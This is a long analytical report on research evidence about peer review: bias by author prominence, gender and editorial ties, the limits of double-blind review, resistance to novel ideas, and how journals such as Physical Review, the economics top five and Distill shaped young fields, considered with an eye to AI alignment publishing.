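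The citation evidence does not directly contradict the experiments with names, because prominence can also attract citations. A well-known economist gives more talks and has more former students, so people may cite that economist's paper more than an equally good one by a stranger. Suppose reviewers are lenient with prominent authors, so their papers deserve 10% fewer citations than other papers with the same ratings. If prominence raises their citations by 40%, they will end up with 26% more than the other papers. These figures are invented, but they show how favouritism in review could look like stricter standards for prominent authors in the citation data.

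It is therefore unclear whether reviewers at the economics journals were strict with prominent authors or readers were generous to them. The experiment by Huber and colleagues is better evidence of how an author's name affects reviewers, because it held the paper's quality constant. The economics data cover far more papers, however, and make it less likely that leading journals routinely published weak work by famous people.

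Card and DellaVigna found that editors gave significantly more weight to recommendations from highly published reviewers, even though these predicted citations no better than recommendations from other reviewers. Editors might do better to consider how carefully a reviewer has read the paper.

### Women's papers

Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2020) applied the same citation test to gender in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, using data on nearly 30,000 submissions to the same four economics journals. They found that papers by women collected about 25% more citations than similar papers by men with the same reviewer ratings. Male and female reviewers did not differ in how they rated women's papers relative to men's, so if women faced a higher bar, reviewers of both sexes applied it.

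Editors mostly followed the reviewers. According to the 2019 working paper by Card and colleagues, papers written only by women and sent out for review had a 12.3% chance of an invitation to revise and resubmit. If editors had chosen papers to maximise expected citations, the chance would have been 18.5%. In the published version, the shortfall is 1.7 percentage points for papers with female authors. This shortfall is smaller largely because many of those papers also have male authors, and the study found no shortfall for mixed teams whose most published author was a man.

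An alternative explanation is that women write the kind of papers that attract citations but that reviewers do not reward. Card and colleagues looked at 1,719 published papers and found that women's tended to be more empirical and to contain less formal modelling. Adjusting for this reduced women's citation advantage in that sample from about 12% to 9%, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm or rule out the explanation. The bias would be larger if women receive fewer citations than men for work of equal quality, and the 141 economists surveyed by Card and colleagues believed that they receive about 6% fewer. If the economists are right, even equal citations would mean that reviewers had held women to a higher standard.

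The citation test is more credible for gender than for prominence because the suspected distortions differ. Prominence plausibly brings extra citations, so prominent authors' papers could be cited more even if they didn't face a higher bar. Women's papers are suspected of getting fewer citations than comparable papers by men, which makes their citation advantage harder to dismiss.

In the largest dataset, by contrast, reviewers and editors treated manuscripts by women, or with women among the authors, somewhat more favourably than those by men. The study, *Peer review and gender bias* (Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues, 2021), covered 145 journals across many fields, with about 1.7 million authors and 740,000 reviewers. The advantage was clearest in biomedicine and health, and women fared relatively less well in the social sciences and humanities. Akst notes in *No Gender Bias in Peer Review*,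 an article about the study, that women also submitted fewer manuscripts. If some women held papers back until the work was stronger, their favourable outcomes could hide a higher standard.

In *Peer Review Study Compromises Response to Gender Bias*, the microbiologist Ada Hagan disputed the findings with data from 108,000 submissions to 13 microbiology journals. She writes that women who were corresponding authors consistently had worse outcomes than men at those journals. Fox and Paine (2019) reported results between these two in *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals*, which covers more than 23,000 manuscripts in ecology and evolution. Papers with female first authors were as likely to reach reviewers, but received slightly worse scores and were rejected more often after review. Differences in the authors' roles on the papers seemed to explain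 part of the gap.

Experiments with blinding have not settled whether reviewers are biased against women. At the web search conference, the odds of a positive recommendation were 0.78 times as high for papers with a woman among the authors, but a difference of that size could easily have been chance. Tomkins and colleagues compared it with results from other studies and found that all 11 estimates were unfavourable to women. Some of those estimates came from journals that had changed their review policy, where other trends can be mistaken for effects of the change. After *Behavioral Ecology* adopted double-blind review in 2001, for example, it published more papers with female first authors, but researchers disagree about whether comparable journals that made no such change saw the same increase.

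Women seem to face a penalty at some journals and not at others, and where it exists it is usually smaller than the effect of a famous name. The economics result is the most worrying because the researchers tried to hold quality fixed. A simple comparison would have missed the penalty, because men and women were invited to revise their papers at similar rates before any adjustment for their earlier publications.

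### Editors' colleagues

Personal ties might bias editors, but they also give them information. An editor who has heard a colleague present a paper, argued about its weak points and seen earlier drafts knows more about it than two reviewers who read it once.

In *Networks and productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) used more than 50,000 articles from 30 economics and finance journals to try to separate favouritism from better information. They compared a university's output in a journal while one of its staff was editor with its output there in other years, adjusting for changes in the university's overall output and the journal's size, and for the university's usual success there. The university's output in the journal roughly doubled during the editor's term and fell again soon after the editor left.

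Brogaard and colleagues considered three explanations for why editors publish more of their colleagues' papers. If editors were accepting weaker papers from colleagues, the extra papers should have collected fewer citations. But papers from the editor's university collected about 10% to 20% more, and almost none of the difference came from authors citing themselves or from citations within the journal. If hosting a journal made the whole department more productive, the department should also have published more in other journals, but it did not. They favoured the third explanation, that editors have better information about their colleagues' work. At a selective journal, an editor who can't tell whether an unusual paper is brilliant or wrong will probably reject it. An editor who knows the work well can accept the brilliant papers, which raises both the number of colleagues' papers and their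 average quality.

Counting papers by university, however, mixes editors' own papers with those of their colleagues. Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, separated the two for board members of 106 economics journals from 1990 to 2011. They counted both editors who make decisions and associate editors, who mainly review papers. When someone joined a journal's board, that person's department published 27% more there, but board members wrote or co-wrote 73% of the extra papers. In a sample of 28 journals nearly identical to the one Brogaard and colleagues used, board members accounted for essentially all of the increase. Colleagues' papers without a board member as co-author rose by only about 11%, and only after six years.

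This also changes what the citations seem to show. Brogaard and colleagues compared papers by people connected to the editor with other papers in the same journal. Ductor and Visser measured how citations to a department's papers changed when one of its members joined the board. They found no significant change for colleagues' papers that had no board member as co-author. Their margin of error allows for a gain of about 4%, but not one of 10% or more. Board members' single-authored papers, however, received about 24% fewer citations than the papers they published in the same journal when they were not on its board.

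Ductor and Visser conclude that board members benefit from their position, and they found little sign that members either favour colleagues or discover neglected papers. They also found that shorter articles and editorials did not explain the drop in citations. Board members may have published some of the extra papers simply because they submit more often to a journal they know well, and the data do not show how many of their papers it rejected.

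The 2022 study is stronger evidence on who publishes the extra papers, because it counts the two groups separately. It weakens the claim that editors find overlooked good papers among their colleagues' work, but it doesn't show that friendships are harmless. Carrell, Figlio and Lusher studied submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources* and found that professional networks influenced both editors' decisions and reviewers' recommendations. As Ductor and Visser report, the desk-rejection rate was 4.6 percentage points lower for authors who had ever been colleagues of the journal's editors than for other authors. The average rate was 37%.

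Ductor and Visser suggest that journals could refuse papers by members of their own boards. This would remove the clearest opportunity for abuse, but it would also make board membership less attractive. The drawback would be especially serious in alignment, where a board with enough expertise to judge the field could include many of the people doing its best-known work. A milder rule would have an unconnected editor handle these papers, though in a small field that editor may still be a friend or former co-author.

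### What blinding can do in a small field

Double-blind review should help most when reviewers would otherwise rely on an author's name and cannot work out who wrote the paper, but often they can. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost in which software identified authors with 40% to 50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Human reviewers often guess wrong, but a preprint can show them who wrote the paper. The American Economic Association abandoned double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain and partly so that reviewers could spot conflicts of interest.

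In alignment, reviewers may have read a preprint or an online post about the work months before a submission arrives. Even if they haven't, they could recognise who wrote some papers. Tomkins and colleagues observe that researchers cannot anonymise work on a large, well-known computer system, and the same applies to an AI company's experiments on its own unreleased model. A theorist who has spent years developing one unusual idea is also hard to disguise.

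Partial blinding can still help. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the rejection rates with names visible were 23% for Smith and 65% for Inoua. As a rough illustration, suppose the journal hides the names, but half of the reviewers recognise Smith's work and none recognise Inoua's. Smith's expected rejection rate rises to about 36% and Inoua's falls to 48%, so the gap shrinks from 42 percentage points to about 12. The improvement in a small field would probably be less, because a reviewer who knows most of the people working on a subject may take an unfamiliar paper as a sign that its author is a newcomer.

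Newcomers seem to fare better under double-blind review. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences, found that people new to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. The comparison adjusts for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences choose their own review policies, and those that welcome newcomers may be more likely to choose double-blind review. Newcomers may matter especially in a young field if they are more likely to bring unfamiliar ideas.

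Hiding names from reviewers appears to have only modest drawbacks. At the web search conference, 47 of 121 blinded reviewers had conflicts of interest on record, compared with 59 of 121 who could see the authors, a difference that could be due to chance. Software detected some of those conflicts automatically, and a journal could have a staff member check the rest. But even when reviewers are blinded, an action editor who knows who wrote a paper can still desk-reject a stranger's work or send a friend's to reviewers likely to approve of it.

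## Does peer review hold back unfamiliar ideas?

Hiding authors' names does not reduce bias against a paper's content. People who call peer review conservative may mean that reviewers favour results they already believe, that they mark work down for being new, or that eminent researchers keep rivals out of their fields. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a reviewer could welcome a new method as long as it confirmed a favourite theory, and a leading scientist could deter newcomers without reviewing their papers.

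### Results that reviewers already believe

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence for one's own views readily and to find fault with evidence against them. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested reviewers for it using a dispute among psychologists over whether children lose interest in an activity once they stop being rewarded for it. Behaviourists, who used rewards to change behaviour, mostly denied that they do. Mahoney sent 75 past reviewers for a behaviourist journal a report of an invented experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles.

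Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the rewards seemed to do harm. Another group saw no results. The rest saw ambiguous results with a discussion section that argued for one side or the other. Sixty-seven reviewers replied, and Mahoney scored their ratings from 0 to 6.

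| Version of the paper | Rating of methods | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive results | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contrary results | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, supportive discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, contrary discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated identical methods more highly when the results supported their views. The last column shows how often they pointed out a mistake that Mahoney had not planned. The manuscript said that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read supportive results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read contrary results.

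A behaviourist could reply that reviewers should suspect a mistake when a result contradicts many earlier experiments. That is a fair reason to read contrary papers closely, but it doesn't excuse missing the same error in a paper whose result they welcome.

The experiment was small and used a single topic. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they reviewed for, and didn't send the paper to any known opponents of behaviourism. Without that comparison, we can't be sure the reviewers were defending a belief, since other psychologists might also have found one version more convincing. Reviewers also gave their lowest recommendations to the versions with ambiguous results, whichever side the discussion took, so they seem to have cared about clear findings as well as agreeable ones.

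Mahoney suggested asking reviewers to judge a study's question and methods without seeing the results. But he saw a difficulty, because the reviewers hardly agreed about the methods. Their intraclass correlation on that rating was 0.03, although they had predicted 0.69 on average.

Later experiments mostly tested for a related preference, for studies that find an effect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend it, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. But Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results?* reports that a more recent preregistered field experiment in psychology found a fairly small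 preference for statistically significant results.

A preference for positive results is different from hostility to unfamiliar ideas. It can help a strange idea whose experiment worked and hurt a careful study that failed to confirm a popular idea.

### Work marked down for being new

The best evidence that experts penalise novelty comes from grant proposals. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real competition for new approaches to endocrine disease at an American medical school. They asked 142 researchers at the school to each score 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, without seeing the authors' names.

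To measure novelty, they had a librarian tag each proposal with keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords, about average, has 66 possible pairs.

The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale, after adjustments for topic, format and the author's record. A little novelty raised scores, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. The penalty was no larger when the evaluator worked on something similar, which suggests that evaluators were not protecting their own work from competition. Boudreau and colleagues think it more likely that experts misjudged very novel proposals because they relied on knowledge built up from familiar ones.

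The experiment is less conclusive about novelty than one might expect from its 2,130 scores. It assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but the proposals' novelty was not random, and the novelty estimate uses only the 72 proposals from within the school. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for many differences between proposals, but they could not rule out that very novel ideas really do turn out worse on average.

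Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for signs of resistance to novelty in about a million articles published in 2001. They scored each article by counting the pairs of journals in its reference list that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Only 11% of articles had any new pairs, and more than half of those had just one, according to VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science*. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

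Highly novel articles appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited. Yet over 14 years, their odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1% of articles in their field and year were 40% higher. They were less likely than other articles to be highly cited in the first three years, and the recognition they later received came mainly from other fields.

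Leading journals may therefore have missed some important work. But the data do not include rejected papers, and researchers may have sent their unusual papers to specialist journals first. Editors also have a reason to pass over unusual papers that they recognise as good. Impact factors count only citations to recent papers, so a journal gains little from a paper that becomes famous ten years later.

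In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied about 27,000 manuscripts, including ones that editors rejected, submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 journals in the physical sciences. For every pair of journals that a manuscript cited, they compared how often the two are cited together in the literature with how often they would be if references were shuffled at random. Their novelty score is based on a manuscript's most unusual pairs and their conventionality score on its typical pairs, so a manuscript can score highly on both.

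They found no general penalty for novelty. Editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. The gap for conventionality was larger, at 19.9 points, though *Cell* was an exception. The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. Reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty overall, and reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often, and at *Cell* 18 points more often.

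The main weakness is that many rejected manuscripts are missing from the data, because the researchers usually needed a published version to measure novelty. They could not find one for nearly half of *Cell*'s rejections. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 30 of each. If 50 of the rejected ordinary manuscripts but only 35 of the rejected novel ones are later published elsewhere, the measured acceptance rates will be 38% for ordinary work and 46% for novel work, although the journal treated them the same. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a severe distortion is unlikely. They had the original files for some *Cell* submissions, and novelty measured from those also predicted acceptance.

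These studies can all be right, because they use different standards of novelty. If Wang and colleagues' 11% is a guide, the most novel fifth of manuscripts at the 49 journals must include many that were unusual but not unprecedented. A penalty on only the most novel 1% might not show up in the average for that fifth. Novel work may also be delayed. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) reports, from data on 700,000 publications, that journals took longer to handle more novel papers.

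None of the measures captures a paper's argument. A paper with a routine conclusion will score as novel if it uses a statistical technique from a distant field, and one that rejects its field's central assumption will score as ordinary if it cites the same journals as everyone else. The finding that novel papers do well at 49 journals therefore reveals little about how those journals treat dissent.

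### Eminent scientists and their rivals

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. From a list of about 13,000 eminent researchers, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

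They needed to estimate what would have happened if these stars had lived. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, they used software to find other articles on the same topic, judging by keywords and wording but not by citations or co-authorship. They treated each group of articles as a small subfield and counted its new papers each year. They built comparison subfields the same way around papers by eminent researchers who were still alive. Each comparison paper came from the same journal and year as a star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations and a lead researcher of similar age. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The two groups had followed similar paths until the deaths, so a difference afterwards is reasonable evidence that the deaths had an effect.

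After a star's death, former co-authors published about 21% less in the subfield than the comparison would predict, and everyone else published about 9% more. Co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by 5%, which could be chance. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%, but no more little-cited papers. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but drew on newer research and on work from other areas.

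Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had directly blocked outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues suggest instead that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, non-collaborators' output rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars but by only about 4% after the deaths of the others, an increase that could be due to chance.

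The stars' co-authors may have had more direct influence. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders' output rose by 16% where the star's co-authors had written few journal editorials, which the researchers used as a rough sign of being an editor, and by 9% where they had written many. Entry was also weaker where more of the co-authors had sat on grant panels. These are correlations, and not all of the differences are statistically clear. The counts also leave out ordinary reviewing. A star who never edits a journal may still review many of a rival's papers, so the study does not rule out a role for peer review.

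The deaths did not clearly benefit science as a whole either. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

### The case for scepticism

A defender of peer review could accept much of this evidence and still say that reviewers are doing their job, because most unfamiliar ideas are wrong and readers rely on reviewers to be hard to convince. Famous rejections, such as *Nature*'s refusal of Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, are poor evidence against this view because nobody collects the cases in which reviewers were right to say no. The citation data also show that highly novel papers rarely become hits, even though their odds are better. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one of the most cited in its field, 40% higher odds give a highly novel paper a chance of about 1.4%.

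An improbable claim needs more evidence than a plausible one. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers give one claim a 50% chance of being true and another a 5% chance. They test each with an experiment that gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 4% of the time if it is false. After a positive result, the first claim is 95% likely to be true, but the second is only 51% likely. Reviewers who ask for a replication of only the second experiment are therefore holding both claims to the same standard of proof.

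The same figures could explain why grant panels might be harder on novelty than journals are. Before the experiments, the improbable claim has an 8% chance of a positive result and the even bet has 42%, so a panel that wants discoveries will prefer the even bet. Once both experiments have succeeded, each has raised confidence in its claim by about 45 percentage points, so a journal gains as much from publishing either. Teplitskiy and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, using a model by Gross and Bergstrom. Reviewers by definition doubt a surprising idea, and an author with finished results can overcome those doubts in a way that a grant applicant cannot.

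This is a good defence of asking for more evidence, but it assumes that reviewers know roughly how improbable a claim is. If the claim they thought was 5% likely actually had a 30% chance of being true, the positive result would make it 90% likely, and reviewers who treated it as 50% likely would reject a lot of good work. Reviewers' scepticism also can't explain or justify the loss of ideas that outsiders never submit.

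### In a field without an orthodoxy

None of these studies covers AI alignment, so what follows is inference. In an established field, reviewers who doubt a strange claim can usually point to many earlier results that contradict it. Alignment reviewers have fewer such results, so their low opinion of an unfamiliar idea is more likely to reflect their own school of thought. But familiar ideas in alignment have had less testing too, so reviewers should probably be more sceptical of those than reviewers in older fields need to be, rather than accept more unfamiliar ideas on trust.

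Confirmation bias would also work differently in alignment. If Mahoney was right about his reviewers' views, a contrary paper would have struggled with almost any of them, whereas in alignment the action editor's choice of reviewers would matter more. If editors draw on every school of thought, how the bias affects a paper depends on which reviewers it happens to get. A journal whose editors draw on only one school may create an orthodoxy that the field didn't have before.

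Alignment has had less time than the life sciences to produce dominant figures, but newcomers may still hesitate to challenge its best-known researchers. A journal could make this worse by filling its board with those researchers and their co-authors. However, Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping might help a field at its beginning, because researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on each other's work. They had no data on that stage. An alignment journal could compromise by being strict about how well a paper supports its conclusions and open-minded about its starting assumptions, but reviewers from different schools will not always agree on which claims are assumptions and which are conclusions that need support.

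## How have editors' decisions shaped young fields?

Researchers think about where they could publish before they commit to a project, and they drop some projects at that stage. Editors never see those projects, so a journal's records show only part of its influence.

### How acceptance chances affect what people attempt

Suppose a researcher has a free year and two possible projects. The conventional one has a 60% chance of acceptance at the field's main journal, and the unusual one has a 20% chance. The researcher would enjoy the unusual project more, so on an invented scale it is worth 6 points after allowing for effort, and the conventional one is worth 3. Publishing either project in the journal adds 10 points of career value.

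The conventional project is then worth 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 points and the unusual one 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8, so the researcher chooses the conventional one. The researcher would choose the unusual project only if its extra interest exceeded the career value of a paper multiplied by the difference in acceptance chances. Here the extra interest is 3 and the product is 10 × 0.4 = 4.

| Career value of a paper | Chance for the unusual project | Conventional project | Unusual project |
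|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 35% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 5 (the researcher has a permanent job) | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| 20 (employers count only this journal) | 35% | 15 | 13 |

If the journal raises the unusual project's chances to 35%, the researcher switches to it when a paper is worth 10 points, but not when employers have made a paper worth 20. A given difference in acceptance chances matters more when a career depends more on one journal. The journal influences only people who are nearly undecided. A researcher who valued the unusual project at 10 points would do it even with a 20% chance of acceptance.

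Editors can change a paper's chances of publication in several ways. They define the journal's scope, which excludes some work entirely. They set the standard of proof, and a demand for experimental results makes a purely theoretical paper hard to publish. They choose the reviewers, who may or may not share an unusual paper's assumptions. They can also offer prizes, though someone then has to judge the entries. Distill, a web journal about machine learning, offered $10,000 prizes for clear explanations. Its 2018 prize attracted 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long, and by August that year the editors had not managed to pick a winner.

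Career credit is probably the most powerful influence, but universities and other employers, not editors, decide how much credit a paper in a given journal earns.

### Bell's theorem and the physics journals

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, predicts only the probabilities of many measurement results. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix the results in advance. In 1964 John Bell proved that no theory of this kind can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics if measuring one particle cannot affect another far away. His proof includes an inequality that experiments can test. Questions about what quantum theory means and whether it is complete belong to a field called the foundations of quantum mechanics.

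Bell's theorem later became central to research on quantum computing, but hardly anyone noticed it at first. Murgueitio Ramírez recounts in *On how Epistemological Letters changed the foundations of quantum mechanics* that Bell published it in *Physics*, a journal that lasted only from 1964 to 1968 and whose editors wanted to select papers that deserved every physicist's attention. In the three years after publication, only Bell cited the paper, while every other paper in the issue received at least two citations. The editors had recognised an important paper, but publishing it did not get physicists to read it.

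John Clauser, who ran one of the first tests of the theorem, blamed hostility to the subject. He recalled famous physicists at Columbia University warning him that work on foundations would ruin his career. He also remembered a policy statement in which Samuel Goudsmit, the editor of the *Physical Review*, recommended rejecting papers on foundations unless they were mathematical and made new quantitative predictions. Murgueitio Ramírez points out that this policy would have excluded classic essays by Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr.

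The rules Goudsmit published were milder than Clauser remembered. In a July 1973 editorial in *Physical Review D*, he complained about long, vague papers on fundamental theory that contained little mathematics. He asked authors to state their assumptions clearly and to show that these explained new observations, revealed new relations between known results, or were simpler than existing assumptions. Authors also had to consider whether new experiments could test their ideas. He did not single out quantum foundations. The editorial came too late to explain why physicists ignored Bell in the 1960s, although Goudsmit may have applied similar rules informally before 1973.

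Goudsmit's journals did publish work on the subject when it involved experiments. *Physical Review Letters* carried the 1969 paper in which Clauser and three colleagues turned Bell's theorem into a practical experiment and, in 1972, the first results from Clauser's own test. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) describes an earlier case. In 1967 the Harvard physicist Costas Papaliolios submitted a test of a different hidden-variable theory, and the reviewer wanted it published, provided that Papaliolios discussed possible improvements and planned to continue. Goudsmit's standard of proof seems to have favoured experiments over arguments about what quantum theory means, without keeping the whole subject out.

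Other pressures were probably stronger. Most physicists believed that the mathematician John von Neumann had already proved hidden variables impossible, and that Bohr had answered Einstein's objections to quantum mechanics. Jobs also became scarce as the United States government cut research funding. Murgueitio Ramírez cites a 1971 count of 1,053 applicants for 53 physics jobs. When the physicist Edward Fry asked the National Science Foundation to fund a test of Bell's theorem, the reviewers objected to spending money on what they saw as a fruitless pursuit, though they did not dispute the physics.

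Bell understood these risks. When Alain Aspect, a French physicist, came to him with a plan for a better experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position. Aspect did, so he could risk working on something that might not help his career. Freire Junior (2022) writes in *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* that Clauser struggled to get a permanent post because American physicists doubted that his work was real physics. But attitudes varied between universities. Richard Holt, who tested the theorem as a doctoral student at Harvard, remembered a lack of interest there but no particular stigma.

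Meanwhile, people who cared about Bell's theorem discussed it elsewhere. From 1973 to 1984, a small philosophical institute in Bienne, Switzerland, mailed out 36 issues of *Epistemological Letters*, a newsletter that described itself as not a scientific journal in the ordinary sense. It did without the usual peer review and welcomed unfinished ideas. It printed more than 70 original contributions and over 120 responses, which its editors numbered so that readers could follow each debate. In 1975 the editors invited Bell to answer his critics. The paper he published there the following year drew sixteen responses over five years.

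The formal journal *Foundations of Physics* did less for Bell's theorem in those years. It was founded in 1970 with several eminent physicists on its board, and it also encouraged speculation. But by 1976 only nine of its papers, less than 4% of the total, had cited Bell's 1964 article. The journal covered a much wider range of topics, so an interest in foundations didn't necessarily include Bell's theorem.

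Murgueitio Ramírez argues that the newsletter *Epistemological Letters* helped make quantum foundations respectable. Citations to Bell's paper rose while the newsletter was running, and some of the philosophers who received it began to write about Bell's theorem. He admits that the newsletter's contribution is hard to quantify. The first two experiments, by Clauser and Holt, had given conflicting results, which would have attracted attention without any newsletter.

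Freire gives more weight to Aspect's experiments of 1981 and 1982, which strongly supported quantum mechanics and persuaded many physicists that work on foundations was good physics. This explains more convincingly how the wider profession changed its mind, since most physicists never saw the newsletter and for decades no American library held a complete set. The newsletter probably mattered more to specialists, who used it to work out exactly what Bell's theorem assumed.

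### The top five journals in economics

Economics is an old field, but it offers some of the best evidence on how much a publication can help a career. Economists call five general journals, including the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*, the "top five". In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) studied people hired into tenure-track jobs by the 35 leading American departments. These departments grant or refuse tenure, a permanent appointment, after several years.

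In a 2019 version of the study, Heckman and Moktan estimate that an economist with one top-five article has a 30% chance of getting tenure in a first job. The chance rises to 43% with two articles and 62% with three or more. Articles in other journals help much less, with the highest estimate being 25% for two articles in leading specialist journals. These estimates adjust for how many papers people published and how often other researchers cited them, among other things. By a related calculation, economists with three top-five articles received tenure at about four times the rate of those who had published as much but never in the top five.

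Tenure committees seem to give more weight to the names of the top five economics journals than the influence of their articles would justify. These journals publish a lot of influential work, including 13 of the 20 most cited articles in RePEc, a large economics database. But when Heckman and Moktan ranked economists by how often other researchers had cited their early papers, those in the bottom quarter with two or three top-five articles were much more likely to have tenure than those in the top quarter with none. This comparison uses a smaller sample and does not adjust for differences between departments. Committees may also be responding to quality that citation counts miss.

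Such large rewards give the journals' editors a lot of influence over what economists study. Heckman, who was an editor at one of the five, says that young researchers have often responded to his suggestions with "that is a great idea, but it will not lead to a Top Five." He and Moktan argue that the 40-page limit at most of the journals discourages large empirical projects, which need more space to show how results change under different assumptions. They also suspect that authors adapt their work to the tastes of long-serving editors. The journals' acceptance rates fell from 15% in 1980 to 6% in 2012.

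Heckman and Moktan's study measures the incentive but not how many economists change their projects because of it. They acknowledge this gap and assume that economists respond to incentives as other people do. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. A department could reduce the effect without any change at the journals by reading candidates' papers and giving less weight to where they appeared.

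Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that economists neglect important problems that are difficult to study precisely, because the profession rewards "hard" (precise) research and penalises "soft" research. He recommends more tolerance in both publication and promotion. An editor who demands the same precision on every topic could contribute to this neglect without intending to exclude any topic.

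Editors might be following the field's existing preferences rather than shaping them. Economics may attract people who enjoy formal methods, or economists may value precision because it distinguishes them from other social scientists. In either case, economists would probably neglect some soft topics even if every journal welcomed work on them. The omissions are also hard to measure, because nobody can count the papers economists decided not to write.

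### Distill

Distill's founders tried to use a journal's prestige to encourage work that the academic system undervalued. The journal operated from 2016 to 2021 and published explanations of machine learning, often with interactive diagrams. These included early studies in interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internals. One article used millions of a network's internal responses to images to build a visual map of what the network had learned. Distill also published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell on the need to study people in order to train AI to do what they want.

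Distill's standards were high and partly unusual. In its publishing guide, the journal told reviewers to consider whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, was honest about its weaknesses, and communicated outstandingly well. Authors often needed more than 100 hours to write and illustrate an article. The journal would not consider work substantially the same as something already published elsewhere, because its editors wanted universities to accept Distill as a primary academic journal.

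By August 2018 the journal Distill had published only 12 papers, but more than a million people had visited its site. The papers averaged 23 citations each (Distill, 2018). That would have put the journal in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, but the editors warned that a small journal can more easily publish only influential papers. They also worried that their standards encouraged researchers to hold back early results until they had polished them.

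Three years later the editors stopped accepting papers. They explained in Distill (2021) that they had expected a journal to help authors get academic credit for explanations and interactive articles, but no longer believed this. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in a journal did not persuade conservative ones. They had also come to think that the main reason few people wrote such articles was that the work was demanding and required both scientific and design skills. In terms of the project-choice example, Distill had not raised the career value of a paper by much, and the effort still put most authors off.

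Distill's editors tried to reduce that effort by personally helping authors, sometimes for more than 50 hours on a single article. They were volunteers with other jobs, and several burned out. Helping authors also made it harder to judge their work, because editors had to decide whether to reject articles they had spent weeks improving. Distill ended its formal mentoring policy in 2018, but articles still needed a lot of work and reviews became slower.

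The small size of the field created another conflict, because some of the few people with the skills to write for Distill were its editors. Critics accused the journal of promoting its own staff, even though other editors handled the staff's papers. For this reason, the editors turned down several articles by colleagues that they thought readers would have found valuable. They concluded that most authors would do better to publish on their own websites.

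Distill clearly gave interpretability research a large audience and set an example of how to present it. It is less clear that the journal changed what people studied. Its editors and authors were already enthusiastic about this kind of work and could have published it on their own sites, as some other researchers did using Distill's free template. Interpretability research also kept growing after the journal closed. Distill's main effect may have been on newcomers who joined the field after reading its articles, but readership figures don't measure how many did.

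### The resignations at *Machine Learning*

In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then a leading journal in its field, announced their resignation and their support for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), a rival started in 2000. Their letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, objected to the commercial publisher's access charges of $1,050 a year for institutions and $120 for individuals. The signatories argued that the internet had made papers easy to distribute and that access charges now mainly kept readers away.

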